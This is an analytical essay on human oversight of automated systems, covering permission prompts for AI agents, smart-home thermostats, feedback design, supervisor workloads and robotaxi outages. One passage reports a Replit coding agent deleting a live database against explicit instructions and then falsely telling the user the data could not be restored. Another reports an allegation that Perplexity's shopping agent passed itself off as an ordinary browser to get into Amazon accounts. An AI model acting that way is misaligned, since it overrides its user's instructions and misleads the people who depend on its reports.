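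Both surveys rely on what volunteers said about themselves, and people probably understate their own carelessness. Salerno and colleagues also cite a separate report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93 percent of its permission requests. That figure doesn't show how many requests users read, because most of the requests may have deserved approval.

Asking is less useful when the tenant approves requests carelessly. Suppose she mistakenly approves half of the actions she does not want. The expected loss from asking is then 1 plus half of (1 − *p*)*C*, and the range of *p* in which asking is the best option shrinks from 0.2–0.98 to about 0.87–0.96. Over much of the old range, the system would do better to do nothing than to ask. A careless click is also weak evidence that the user wanted the action, whatever it may imply about her responsibility for it.

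Users cannot judge some approval requests even if they read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Users' review of the agent's actions played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, often through a setting nicknamed "YOLO mode", and in 31 the request was uninformative. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the file may contain any instructions. A useful request would list the files the command will change or delete.

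Wu and colleagues found some support for giving people something concrete to check. Developers who inspected "diffs", line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code, less often approved four kinds of risky action, including destructive commands, without close review. This is only a correlation, and careful people may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review risky actions closely.

Another remedy is to have people write rules in advance instead of approving each action. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on another AI model to review them, and some wrote policies about which consequences they would allow. The policies stopped fewer of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority than either of the other methods did. Participants had set most of their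 rules to "ask", so they still had to decide at the moment of action, and they then explicitly approved most of the overreach. Advance rules reduce the number of questions only if people are willing to write "always" or "never".

Many users rely on interrupting the agent instead. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69 percent said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, and 57 percent of Wu and colleagues' respondents watched the output and intervened when needed. Wu and colleagues also cite Claude Code usage records in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have shifted their attention from approving actions to correcting them, rather than given up control.

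That can be a sensible trade when the work is slow, visible and easy to reverse, but it does not protect against an action that takes effect at once. The respondents' main reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent), chosen a poor approach (54 percent) or changed more than they had requested (51 percent). Only 34 percent cited a risky or destructive command.

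A refusal can be ambiguous as well. A user who refuses to let an agent delete a folder may want it to leave that folder alone, or to stop deleting things to free up space. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let people reject either one action or the whole approach. They also warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired.

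### How much automation people want

People may prefer a more automatic system even when they feel they are losing control. In 2003 Louise Barkhuus and Anind Dey compared three levels of interactivity, using mobile phone applications as examples. With "personalisation", users specify in advance how the phone should behave in a given situation. With "passive context-awareness", the phone shows them new information about the situation and they decide what to change. With "active context-awareness", the phone changes its behaviour on its own.

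Participants in Barkhuus and Dey's study preferred both kinds of context-awareness to personalisation, even though they felt less in control with them. Barkhuus and Dey had expected them to prefer personalisation. Nova (2007), in *User experience of automation on context-aware applications*, quotes their conclusion that people will accept a large degree of autonomy as long as an application's usefulness outweighs the drawback of limited control. Barkhuus and Dey also warned that users who liked an active service at first might become frustrated and turn it off. A phone's owner can do that easily, but a tenant can't turn off a program that her landlord has installed, so we can't tell whether she likes it from the fact that she still has it.

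*Perceptions of Autonomy* (Ball and Callaghan, 2011) surveyed 159 people about four ways of running a smart home. At one extreme, a program learns the occupants' behaviour and makes its own rules. At the other, the occupants write all the rules. In between, the program can propose rules that take effect only when someone confirms them, or offer suggestions while the occupants write their own.

When asked about these styles in general, over 80 percent rated writing all the rules themselves as useful or very useful, compared with about 60 percent for full autonomy. They answered differently when asked about particular equipment. For heating, 39 percent wanted the program to propose rules for confirmation, 30 percent wanted to write rules with its suggestions, 16 percent wanted full autonomy, and only 13 percent wanted to write all the rules unaided. For entertainment, 28 percent wanted to write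 the rules unaided, perhaps because sensors can detect little about taste. More than 80 percent said it would be useful to choose the style separately for each part of the home.

Ball and Callaghan concluded that smart homes need "adjustable autonomy", which lets users raise or lower how much the system does on its own. Most of the respondents had a university degree and used computers heavily, and they were reacting to an animated video rather than a home they lived in. Their answers also changed between the general and the specific questions, which suggests that their opinions were not very stable.

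The two researchers then built such a system for a test flat at the University of Essex and tried it on people. In their model, every rule has a confidence level between 0 and 1. When the program detects an occupant doing something new, it creates a rule with a low level, perhaps 0.1, and raises it each time she repeats the action. A rule might need 0.9 to take effect. At full autonomy, the program can raise a rule to that level by itself. At the next setting down, it can reach only 0.75, and an occupant has to confirm the rule before it takes effect. Occupants can also write their own rules at any setting, and these always have a level of 1.

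Participants were much less worried about control when the program had to get its rules confirmed, or "put it in writing first", as one described it. Confirming rules also takes far fewer requests than confirming every action. A tenant could approve "turn the heat down after two hours without movement" once and never see another request about it. But before approving it, she would have to think of the evenings when she sits still, and a good request would mention them. Some participants expected even these requests to become annoying.

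Many of them were willing to let the program control the lights and air conditioning because they thought mistakes there would not matter much, but they were reluctant to let it open the curtains. That judgement suits healthy adults in mild weather. For the woman in the chair, a mistake with the heating is far more dangerous than one with the curtains. The right amount of autonomy depends on who lives in the flat as well as on the equipment.

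In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, differences between developers explained about 28 percent of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents. Differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained about 2 percent, and most of the variation remained unexplained. Defaults that are the same for every user will therefore suit many people badly, even if the maker sets a different one for each task.

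But letting people adjust a system's autonomy does not make them careful. In many of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review, and they did not use more safeguards to compensate. An adjustable system should therefore have some limits that apply at every setting. For example, the temperature in an occupied flat should never fall below a safe minimum, whichever style the tenant has chosen.

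### Conflicts over who chooses

All these designs assume that the system can identify whose choice counts. In Ball and Callaghan's model, rules written by the user always have full confidence, a principle they call "User is King". This principle doesn't settle which rule applies when two users write opposite ones. Bellotti and Edwards come closer to addressing this problem, as they want people to have control over both the system and other users' actions that affect them, especially where interests conflict.

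Landlords and tenants often come into conflict over these systems, because the landlord chooses the equipment and the tenants have to live with it. Tenants of a Manhattan apartment building sued after their landlord installed an electronic lock that people could open with a phone app. Some of them did not want the app or could not use it. In a 2019 settlement, the landlord agreed to give them ordinary keys. The lock stayed, and tenants who liked the app could keep using it.

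The same approach would suit the heating system. The landlord can reasonably set an upper limit, since he may be paying for the fuel, and can turn the heat off in a flat with a burst pipe. Within a safe range, the tenant should make the final decision, because she is the one who gets cold and knows when she is at home. If she prefers a plain dial to a learning program, the landlord should be able to give her one without disconnecting her from the heat pump.

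Conflicts inside a household can be more dangerous. In 2018 the journalist Nellie Bowles interviewed more than 30 people, including victims of domestic abuse, their lawyers and shelter workers, for the *New York Times*. They described abusers who used connected thermostats, locks, lights and cameras to watch and frighten their partners, sometimes after moving out. One woman's air conditioning switched itself off, and another's front-door code changed every day. Often one person, usually a man, had installed the devices and held the passwords.

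In these cases the system obeyed its authorised user, so better inference or more requests for approval would not have helped. The victim needs to see who has access, be able to remove it, and have a control on the wall that a remote command cannot override. But removing the abuser's access can alert him and make the conflict worse. A maker could let her get help from a trained support worker before anything changes in the account. It could also stop treating the person who installed the device as its permanent owner.

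In the Colorado case, customers of the energy company Xcel had agreed to let it adjust their thermostats at times of high demand, in return for a credit of $100 on joining the programme and $25 a year. They could normally override the adjustment. But on 30 August 2022, a hot day, Xcel declared an energy emergency and locked the thermostats for several hours, leaving about 22,000 customers unable to turn up their air conditioning. Some reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C). Xcel replied that the programme was voluntary and that this was the first such lockout in six years.

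The customers had agreed in advance to let Xcel cut their air conditioning, but Xcel then stopped them from overriding the cut. One argument for such a lock is that if everyone overrides the cut on the hottest afternoon, it fails when the grid is under the most strain, and a blackout would shut off everyone's air conditioning. But a customer who signs up for a credit in spring can't know that she will be ill in August, and some customers may have forgotten that a lock was possible.

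A company can keep most of the benefit without treating every household alike. It could pay more to customers who accept a cut they cannot override, and charge the others a fee for overriding it. It could also end the cut in any home that passes a temperature limit, and exempt people with medical needs. The case for an override is stronger in the block of flats, because the energy company pays the landlord and the tenants never agreed to the cut.

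### Whether a user's permission is enough

A user's choice can also conflict with the wishes of an organisation whose service the system uses. Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account, compare products and place an order. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California, alleging that the agent entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and disguised itself as an ordinary browser.

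In its defence, Perplexity argues that a user who may log in and buy a kettle herself may choose to have an agent do it for her, and that the agent has the same rights as she does. Amazon argues that companies which make purchases for customers should operate openly and respect a shop's decision whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. It also says that such agents create security risks and make shopping on its site worse. Both companies have commercial reasons for their positions. Amazon earns money from advertisements that an agent may ignore, and it offers shopping agents of its own. Perplexity wants people to use its browser.

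In March 2026 a federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She found that Perplexity's agent probably had the customers' permission but not Amazon's, and that US computer-access law required both. Perplexity appealed. A preliminary injunction is a provisional order based on who seems likely to win, so it did not settle the question for other platforms or agents.

Suppose a tenant gives an AI agent the password to her landlord's heating portal and tells it to keep her flat at 21 degrees. She has authorised the agent to act for her, but if the portal's terms forbid automated access, the landlord can object to the agent even though he could not object to her turning the dial every hour. The agent's specification should therefore record whose permission each step needs and require the agent to identify itself to the portal. If the landlord refuses it access, the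 agent should tell the tenant and let her turn the dial herself.

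## Showing people what their own actions have done

A tenant who turns the dial herself still has to find out what effect it had. With an ordinary radiator valve this is easy, because the pipe soon warms under her hand. In a networked system, her action may pass through a thermostat, a server and a scheduling program before any valve moves. Another party's command may block it, or its effect may appear in another room or the following week. It may also train the learning program in a way she did not intend. A display that correctly shows a target of 17 degrees, set by the energy company, can still leave her unsure whether her turn of the dial has failed, is waiting to take effect, or has changed next week's schedule.

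Bellotti and Edwards divide feedback by when it arrives. "Feedforward" shows a person what will happen if she takes an action. If the tenant touches the dial at 7.20 during a peak-hour cut, the thermostat could show that the heating cannot start until eight. In-process feedback shows how an action is progressing, for example that the room is at 18 degrees and rising. Confirmation shows a person what she has done. If the system acts on inferences, she may also need to know why it responded as it did.

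Desktop computers have long given people feedback before, during and after an action, with warnings about irreversible steps, progress bars, and files that appear in their new folder. Bellotti and Edwards pointed out that designers had to invent each of these to overcome difficulties with early interfaces. They complained that researchers building computers into rooms and objects paid little attention to feedback.

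Confirmation can mean that the system received a command, carried it out, or achieved the result the person wanted. When the woman in the chair turned up her dial, she could not have told a slow radiator from a blocked command. A phone app that displays 21 degrees as soon as somebody taps it confirms only that the app registered the tap. The valve has to report that it opened, and only a sensor in the room can confirm that the room got warmer.

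| Action | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenant turns up the dial during a peak-hour cut | The heating cannot start before eight | Request stored; 40 minutes to wait | Heating on since 8.00; room at 18, target 21 |
| A tenant writes a rule that lowers the heat after two hours without movement | Last week the rule would have run nine times, twice just before someone used the dial | No movement for 1 hour 50 minutes; heat goes down in 10 minutes | Heat lowered at 6.40 by the tenant's own rule |
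| The landlord lowers the upper limit for the block | Eleven flats are set above the new limit | 27 of 30 thermostats updated | Eleven flats are cooler than their tenants asked for |

### Before the action

Jo Vermeulen, a computer scientist who worked on these problems at Hasselt University in Belgium, distinguishes feedforward from signs that a control exists. People can see that a wall switch is for pressing, but in an unlabelled row they can't tell which lamp each switch controls. Vermeulen calls this hidden feedforward. False feedforward is worse, as in a fake virus warning whose "Fix Now!" button installs malicious software. The heating dial gives false feedforward during a cut, because the numbers around it lead people to expect heat when they turn it.

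To find out whether people would value better information, Vermeulen and his colleagues built the Feedforward Torch, which combines a phone, a small projector and a laser pointer in one case. When someone points it at a light switch, it projects a picture of the room showing which lamps the switch controls. Seven people used it to turn on a classroom television that ran through a timer, top up a payment card at a terminal, and prepare a lecture hall. All succeeded, and several said they could not have done so without the device or help from the experimenters. They preferred pictures to text, and liked animations when an effect would be delayed or out of sight. However, an experimenter standing behind them secretly chose what the torch projected, and nobody tried the tasks without it. The test suggests that people welcome accurate feedforward, but it does not show how much feedforward helps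 or whether a machine could produce it unaided.

Feedforward is especially useful to people who write "if this, then that" rules for their homes, because they act long before they see the effect. *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy* (2015) traces many misunderstandings to the difference between events, which happen at a moment, and states, which last. "When the last person leaves, turn the heating down" starts with an event. "While nobody is home, turn the heating down" depends on a state, and it leaves unclear whether the heat should come back up when somebody returns. One tenant will assume it does, and another will write a second rule to make sure. In two user studies, people interpreted the same rules inconsistently and made errors when writing rules for a given behaviour.

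*How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) tested whether people could foresee such problems by showing ready-made rules to 153 people online. Half the rules contained one of ten kinds of bug, which involved the order of steps, timing or mistaken expectations. Most kinds made it harder for participants to predict what would happen. The tools people use to write rules may be partly to blame. In *Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces*, Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner compared eight commercial products against nine classes of user error, and warned that such errors can lead to breaches of security and privacy as well as devices doing the wrong thing.

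A rule editor can check for conflicts between rules and let people step through a simulation before turning the rules on. It could also replay a new rule against last week's readings, as in the table. But last week may not have included a visitor or a power cut, so a replay that finds no problems doesn't guarantee there will be none next week.

### While the action is under way

A computer can finish an action before anyone notices that it has begun. Vermeulen proposes "slow-motion feedback", in which the system delays an action and shows what is about to happen. This gives a person more time to step in between when she can first see what is happening and when the action is complete. For example, if the thermostat announces a reduction one second before the valves close, the tenant has one second to object. If the program waits another ten minutes, she has just over ten minutes. Gmail's "undo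 send" button works this way. Gmail holds a message back for between 5 and 30 seconds, rather than retrieving it from the recipient.

Vermeulen tried the idea in a room set up as a small museum. When a film started, projectors drew a line along the walls from the screen to the lamps, and the lamps dimmed only when the line reached them. A visitor could stop this by saying "cancel". Five people from his laboratory, four of whom could program, tried it in an informal study. He reports that the display helped them better understand how the room worked, but the group was small and unusually well prepared. An experimenter stood in for the voice recognition and the motion sensor, so the trial did not show how people would cope when these failed. Vermeulen thought constant projections would be distracting, and suggested the full display mainly for newcomers and people puzzled by something the room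 had done.

A ten-minute delay before lowering the heating does almost no harm, but the same delay before shutting off water from a burst pipe would ruin the floor. The delay is also useless if the recipient doesn't see the message. A better reason to give feedback during heating is that rooms warm slowly. A tenant who feels no change after five minutes may keep turning the dial up and end up with a bedroom at 25 degrees. An estimate that the room will reach 21 degrees at about 7.15 would give her a reason to wait.

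### Asking why

After an action, a person may want to know why something happened as well as what happened. *PervasiveCrystal* (Vermeulen, Vanderhulst and colleagues, 2010) describes a program that answers questions about events in a room full of connected devices. In its example, a museum visitor waves at a screen and a film begins, but the lights go out. He opens a menu of recent events and selects "Why did the lights go out?" The program traces the event back through two rules and shows him that his wave started the film, which triggered the lights to switch off. Buttons beside the answer let him turn the lights back on or open a panel of light controls.

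"Why not" questions are harder to answer because the program has no event to trace. It has to look for rules that could have produced the missing event, and check whether each rule's trigger never occurred or one of its conditions was false. In the museum, the visitor learns that the film didn't start because the camera sensed no motion, then notices that the camera's cable is unplugged. The number of possibilities to check rises exponentially as a system becomes more complex.

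Five volunteers tested an early version, and all found the causes of the events they asked about. Three used the controls successfully without help. The menu filled with near-identical questions when the motion sensor fired repeatedly, and people could not predict what buttons labelled "undo" and "do" would change. The researchers later replaced those labels with ones such as "Stop video".

Lim, Dey and Avrahami compared types of question that people could ask about a context-aware system. According to Vermeulen and colleagues' summary, answers to "why" and "why not" improved understanding and trust the most, while answers to "what if" and "how to" had little effect on either. A "what if" answer is a form of feedforward, so previews may be a poor way to teach people how a system works, even if they can prevent a particular mistake. In a later study, Lim and Dey recommended "why" answers for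 all context-aware applications and "why not" answers for certain situations, including high-risk tasks.

Heating a frail person's flat in January is a high-risk task. At eight on the evening of the accident, the useful question was why the heating had not come back on. A program on the cloud service could not have answered it because the service was down. The thermostat therefore needs to store enough of the rules and its own recent history to answer such questions without a connection.

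### Adjustments that become lessons

PervasiveCrystal handles only written rules. A learning controller also changes its behaviour in response to what people do, and they may not realise they are teaching it. The Nest, which went on sale in 2011, was the first mass-market American thermostat to use machine learning. It built a schedule in about a week from the temperatures people chose, then kept adjusting it. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people from 19 households that had installed one, and ten of the households also kept diaries for about three weeks.

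One man turned the temperature down for his visiting pregnant daughter, who disliked the heat, and the thermostat learned this as a daily preference. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he told the researchers. Another man found that the thermostat often switched to its "Away" setting while his household was at home, so they pressed it to show they were there. Later it rarely switched at all, and he suspected they had pressed it too often. Months afterwards he decided the real problem was its position on the wall. A third man deleted the temporary changes from his schedule, after which the thermostat seemed to stop learning, and he assumed this was probably his fault.

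These owners tried to work out the effects of their own actions with almost no feedback. Some developed workarounds. One erased a chaotic schedule and started over, making no more than three adjustments a day. Another turned off the "Away" function after his home reached about 80°F (27°C) while he was working there, then walked past the sensor every hour for six hours in case the function was still active. Still, more than half of the participants said the thermostat remembered their settings well enough, and many of them kept regular hours or steady temperatures.

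Yang and Newman studied the first version of the Nest and mostly interviewed technically skilled men who had chosen to buy it. If software developers could not tell what they had taught their thermostats, tenants who did not choose the device are unlikely to be able to either.

They suggest letting people mark an unusual adjustment so that the program does not learn from it. The "tonight" button described earlier would do this, but they warn that people may not know at the time that an adjustment is an exception. People may find it easier to tell afterwards, though it is unclear when a system should ask them. They also propose giving small explanations during ordinary use, because few people want to study a thermostat for its own sake. For example, when a tenant chooses 22 degrees for the third evening running, the display could show that the program has learned to use 22 from tomorrow, and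 offer a button to refuse.

Good feedback can help people learn too. One of the Nest owners saw in the thermostat's energy history that his air conditioning was running for ten hours or more a day. He raised the target temperature by one degree, and the running time fell to six or seven hours. The weather may have accounted for part of the difference, but he could at least compare what he had done with what followed. He accepted the warmer rooms because he had chosen them.

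### Effects on other people

The energy company's dispatcher sees the load fall within minutes of a peak-hour cut, but her screen doesn't show cold flats, so she can't tell a harmful cut from a harmless one. Bellotti and Edwards argue that people need to perceive each other's actions in order to respect them, and that they behave more responsibly when others can see what they do. They expected systems that act without our attention to create an even greater need for feedback on how our actions affect others. If the dispatcher's screen also showed how many flats had fallen below 16 degrees since the cut began, without showing whose they were, she would have a reason to end the cut early.

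Bellotti and Edwards also want people to know when they have come across information that belongs to somebody else, and when a system is gathering information about others on their behalf. If a tenant adds a rule to log movement in her hall, it will record her guests too, though she may think of it as a record of her own comings and goings.

Some effects cannot be traced to one person. Suppose thirty flats share a heat pump that can deliver 60 kilowatts, and each flat normally draws 2. On a very cold night every tenant turns the heat up, and each flat calls for 2.4 kilowatts, or 72 in total. The pump falls 12 kilowatts short, and the top floor gets cold. If one tenant turned her dial back, the shortfall would drop only to 11.6 kilowatts. Telling her that she had chilled her neighbours would be unfair, but telling her that her choice made no difference would encourage everyone to ignore the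 problem. The thermostat could show her that the building is short of heat, how much of the shortfall her increase accounts for, and what would happen if all the flats went down by one degree.

Learned schedules also combine different people's actions. One Nest owner lived with two other people and wondered what the thermostat did with all their adjustments. Another set his schedule manually because he did not want the thermostat to learn from his family. If three people's habits together cause the heating to come on at five in the morning, an explanation that names only one of them will probably start an argument without fixing the schedule.

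### Explanations and reports that are wrong

An explanation can be false even when the system works properly. PervasiveCrystal builds its answers from descriptions that developers wrote, and Vermeulen and colleagues assume that these descriptions match what the program does. Suppose the heating system's maker updates it to use the location of tenants' phones to decide whether a flat is empty, but nobody changes the explanation, which still refers to movement. A tenant who reads it will wave at the sensor, and the heat will stay off. The maker should therefore retest the explanations after every update.

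A true explanation can also make people trust a system too much. If the woman's daughter had checked the system from another town and read "Heating reduced because the flat is empty: no movement since 4.40", she might have felt reassured, even though the system had drawn the wrong conclusion from a correct reading. The same message should therefore warn that the sensor misses people who sit still. Higher trust is a benefit only if people also get better at spotting mistakes. To test this, the maker could show tenants a mixture of right and wrong decisions with their explanations, and count how many of the wrong ones they accept.

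AI agents make this problem worse because they usually end a job with their own summary of what they did. A language model writes this summary as it writes any other text, and nothing guarantees that it matches the commands the agent ran. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. By his account, the agent then reported that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. A false report can therefore do damage of its own, since Lemkin would have lost the data if he had believed it. One incident does not show how often agents misreport their work.

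A user can best check what an agent did by looking at a record kept by the system the agent acted on. She can look for an email in her sent folder, compare a purchase with the shop's confirmation and her bank statement, or open the file that the agent reported correcting. If the agent reports that it has set her flat to 21 degrees, she can look at the thermostat, then check the room temperature an hour later.

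The tenant can use these checks on actions that the agent reported, but she would not know where to look for one that it left out. To find those, she needs a complete log that the agent cannot edit. The agent also needs its own login, because if it turns the heating down using her password, the landlord's records will show that she did it herself.

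## Supervising many machines at once, and stopping them

A tenant checking her thermostat watches one machine, but a technician at the heating system's maker may watch hundreds of buildings, and an assistant at a robotaxi company may deal with cars in several cities during one shift. Neither can do the machines' moment-to-moment work, so they set goals, monitor the machines, and step in when something goes wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control.

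In the 1960s William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan of MIT studied how a person on Earth might operate a robot arm on the Moon. A radio signal takes more than two and a half seconds to go there and back, so an operator who steered the arm directly had to move it a little, wait to see the result, and move it again. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed that the operator give a computer beside the arm a small goal, such as picking up a block, and let the computer control the movements. The delay still slowed the operator's orders but no longer interrupted the arm's movements.

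A supervisor may watch a machine that runs continuously, or give it a job and wait for a report. Robotaxi companies mostly use a third arrangement, in which nobody watches a car until its software requests help. One person can cover far more cars this way, but only if the software detects when it needs help, which the heating program failed to do on the January evening.

### How many machines one person can supervise

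In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich proposed a way to estimate how many robots one person can operate, a number they called "fan-out". After an instruction, a robot works well for a while, then gets stuck or drifts off course. The time until its performance falls below an acceptable level is its neglect time, *NT*. The time a person needs to get it going again, including working out what has happened, is the interaction time, *IT*.

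Each robot therefore goes through a cycle that lasts *NT* + *IT*, and it needs the person for *IT* of that. It takes up a fraction *IT*/(*NT* + *IT*) of her time. Dividing all of her time by that fraction gives the number of robots she can keep working:

machines per person = (*NT* + *IT*)/*IT* = *NT*/*IT* + 1.

If each machine can safely run alone for 9.5 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one person can supervise an estimated 9.5/0.5 + 1, or 20, machines.

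With 20 machines the person has no spare time, and the estimate holds only if they need her one after another, exactly 30 seconds apart. If both times instead vary at random around the same averages (following exponential distributions), standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about a minute and a half before she gets to a machine. Three or four of the 20 are then out of action at any moment. With ten machines the average wait is about 20 seconds. If all 20 send a request at once, the last one waits 9.5 minutes while she deals with the other 19.

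A bad design can also score well on the formula. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but doesn't get more work done. A robot that takes orders in formal logic might run alone for longer, but writing the orders could take so much time that the person supervising it gains nothing. Interaction time also rises with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one was doing.

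Nobody can directly observe when a person is thinking about a particular robot, so Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, measured how many robots people could run and how long the robots stayed active, then used the equation to calculate the interaction effort. One way to measure fan-out is to give someone more robots than they can handle and count how many, on average, are working acceptably. A company could test its own staff this way before deciding how many people to hire.

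Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, objected that the estimate assumes ideal conditions, in which the operator switches from robot to robot in sequence and there are no false alarms. If each of the 20 machines sends one false alarm per cycle, and each alarm takes 15 seconds to dismiss, the attention each machine needs per cycle rises to 45 seconds and the limit falls to 13 machines.

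A more serious problem is the assumption that machines need help independently of one another. Crandall and Cummings (2007) state explicitly that the robots in their work on robot teams perform independent tasks. Machines that share a power supply, a cloud service or a software version can all get into difficulty together. The neglect time of 9.5 minutes might be an accurate average over a year of ordinary days, but during a power cut each machine might need help every two minutes. Someone who could manage 20 machines the day before could then manage only five. Each request would probably also take longer to handle, since the situation is unfamiliar. Staffing should therefore depend on how many machines a single event can affect.

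### Experiments on supervising and taking over

One person can direct a very large group of machines by commanding the group as a whole. In OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, Julie Adams of Oregon State University and colleagues studied people who each commanded a swarm of more than 100 drones and ground robots in a mock urban operation. The commander ordered a tactic, such as surrounding a building, and software decided which robots would do what. Body sensors estimated the commander's workload. It often crossed the researchers' threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commanders still completed their missions.

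Very few commanders took part, and all were trained. Their robots also shared a goal, so one order could set dozens moving. But a remote assistant with forty robotaxis has forty passengers going to different places, and an answer for one car usually doesn't help with another.

Supervisors also have to stay alert when nothing happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face for two hours and report the rare times it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed about one in six of these double jumps during the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

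People can become worse at supervising a machine when it is consistently reliable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers several flight-simulation tasks at once while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers noticed more than twice as many of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing as when it stayed constant. With constant reliability, they had apparently come to trust the system and stopped checking it.

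Taking over is slow even for someone who has noticed the problem. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a University of Leeds simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation handed back control. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies of such takeovers and found that the average response time ranged from under a second to nearly 20 seconds, depending on the conditions. Drivers responded more slowly if they had been holding a phone or another device. A remote assistant, unlike these drivers, is not already in the car and first has to find out which street she is looking at.

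In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver behind the wheel. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the investigation centred on the operator's complacency and the car's controllability. The paper describes an "unsafe valley" between two levels of driving automation, where a car drives well enough for people to stop watching but not well enough to be safe unwatched. At level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3 the driver may look away until the car prompts them to take over.

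The fan-out formula cannot account for operators losing practice. Making a machine more reliable lengthens its neglect time, so the formula gives a higher number of machines per person. Each person then sees fewer faults of any one kind and gets less practice at fixing them. Planted faults can keep people in practice. Airports, for example, insert false images of weapons into baggage X-rays and record whether the screeners spot them.

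### Remote staff and the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the clearest figures on robotaxi staffing. In February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars for each assistant. The fleet figure includes parked cars, and the staff figure includes a team that deals with collisions and emergency services, so the ratio in practice could be lower or higher. The assistants answer requests rather than monitor the cars continuously, and a car's software can use or reject their advice.

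If each request takes 30 seconds, 43 cars would fully occupy one assistant by each sending a request every 21.5 minutes. Nobody outside the industry can check whether the real rate is close to this. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to answer, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Markey is a critic of the industry, but on this point his report relies on the companies' own replies.

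The companies also assured him that their software would ignore dangerous advice. However, US accident investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Human assistance can therefore introduce errors as well as correct them.

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for answers stood in streets that were already jammed.

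San Francisco's county transport authority reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled during the December 2025 power outage, in its summary of a March 2026 hearing (SFCTA, 2026). Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, gave almost the same number, but as a count of stoppages lasting at least two minutes. Her version is more plausible, because a car can stall more than once and Waymo had only hundreds of cars in the city (Fortune, 2025).

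Suppose there were 1,600 requests and each needed 30 seconds. Spread evenly over the evening, they would have occupied 70 assistants for less than 12 minutes each. The true number of requests may have been much higher, since the 1,600 leaves out any that were answered within two minutes, and the same assistants also served other cities. Still, the calculation shows how a workforce that looks large enough on average can fall behind when requests arrive together. Markey's report raises concerns about delays of a few hundred milliseconds in the connection between car and assistant, but in San Francisco cars waited in the queue for minutes.

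The requests were also connected. In a commentary on the power cut, Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant may then have to move one car before another can go, which is hard if she sees each car as a separate case.

According to SFCTA, stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that one of the city's emergency dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline. Workers had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand. Since July 2026, a California law has required companies to connect emergency crews to a human operator within 30 seconds. A company can meet that target with a few people on an ordinary day, but during a blackout it needs enough staff to handle both the city's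 calls and the cars' requests.

Waymo eventually suspended its service and directed the whole fleet to pull over and park. It has since updated the software so that it can alert all its cars to a regional outage at once, and they can cross dark junctions without human confirmation. This removes the queue of requests, but also a human check that Waymo had introduced as an early precaution. According to KQED, the company stressed that its cars had crossed the 7,000 junctions without incident. That record is encouraging, but a person had confirmed some of the crossings, so it does not show how the cars perform without help.

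### Designing a stop function

Waymo could order its cars to park because it could still communicate with them. On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan without such an order. Police blamed a "system failure" that affected at least 100 cars, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Gioino (2026) reported that some stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, and that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the suspected failure had triggered the cars' safety stops. It also reported minor collisions, though police said nobody was hurt.

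In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, a passenger named Lu said his car had stopped in the middle of a ring road with lorries speeding past on both sides. The car had stopped as designed, but stopping there was dangerous. Lu said the emergency button was useless and his calls to the number on the screen kept getting cut off.

A stop function therefore needs a safe state, a condition in which the system can remain without hurting anyone while people work out what to do. For cars, engineers call this a "minimal risk condition", and it usually means pulling over. Several companies told Markey that their cars do this when they lose contact with remote staff. He points out in his report that this assumes the car can reach the roadside without remote help.

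| System | What a plain stop causes | A safer state |
|---|---|---|
| Heating in winter | Flats get cold and pipes may freeze | Each thermostat holds a fixed, safe temperature by itself |
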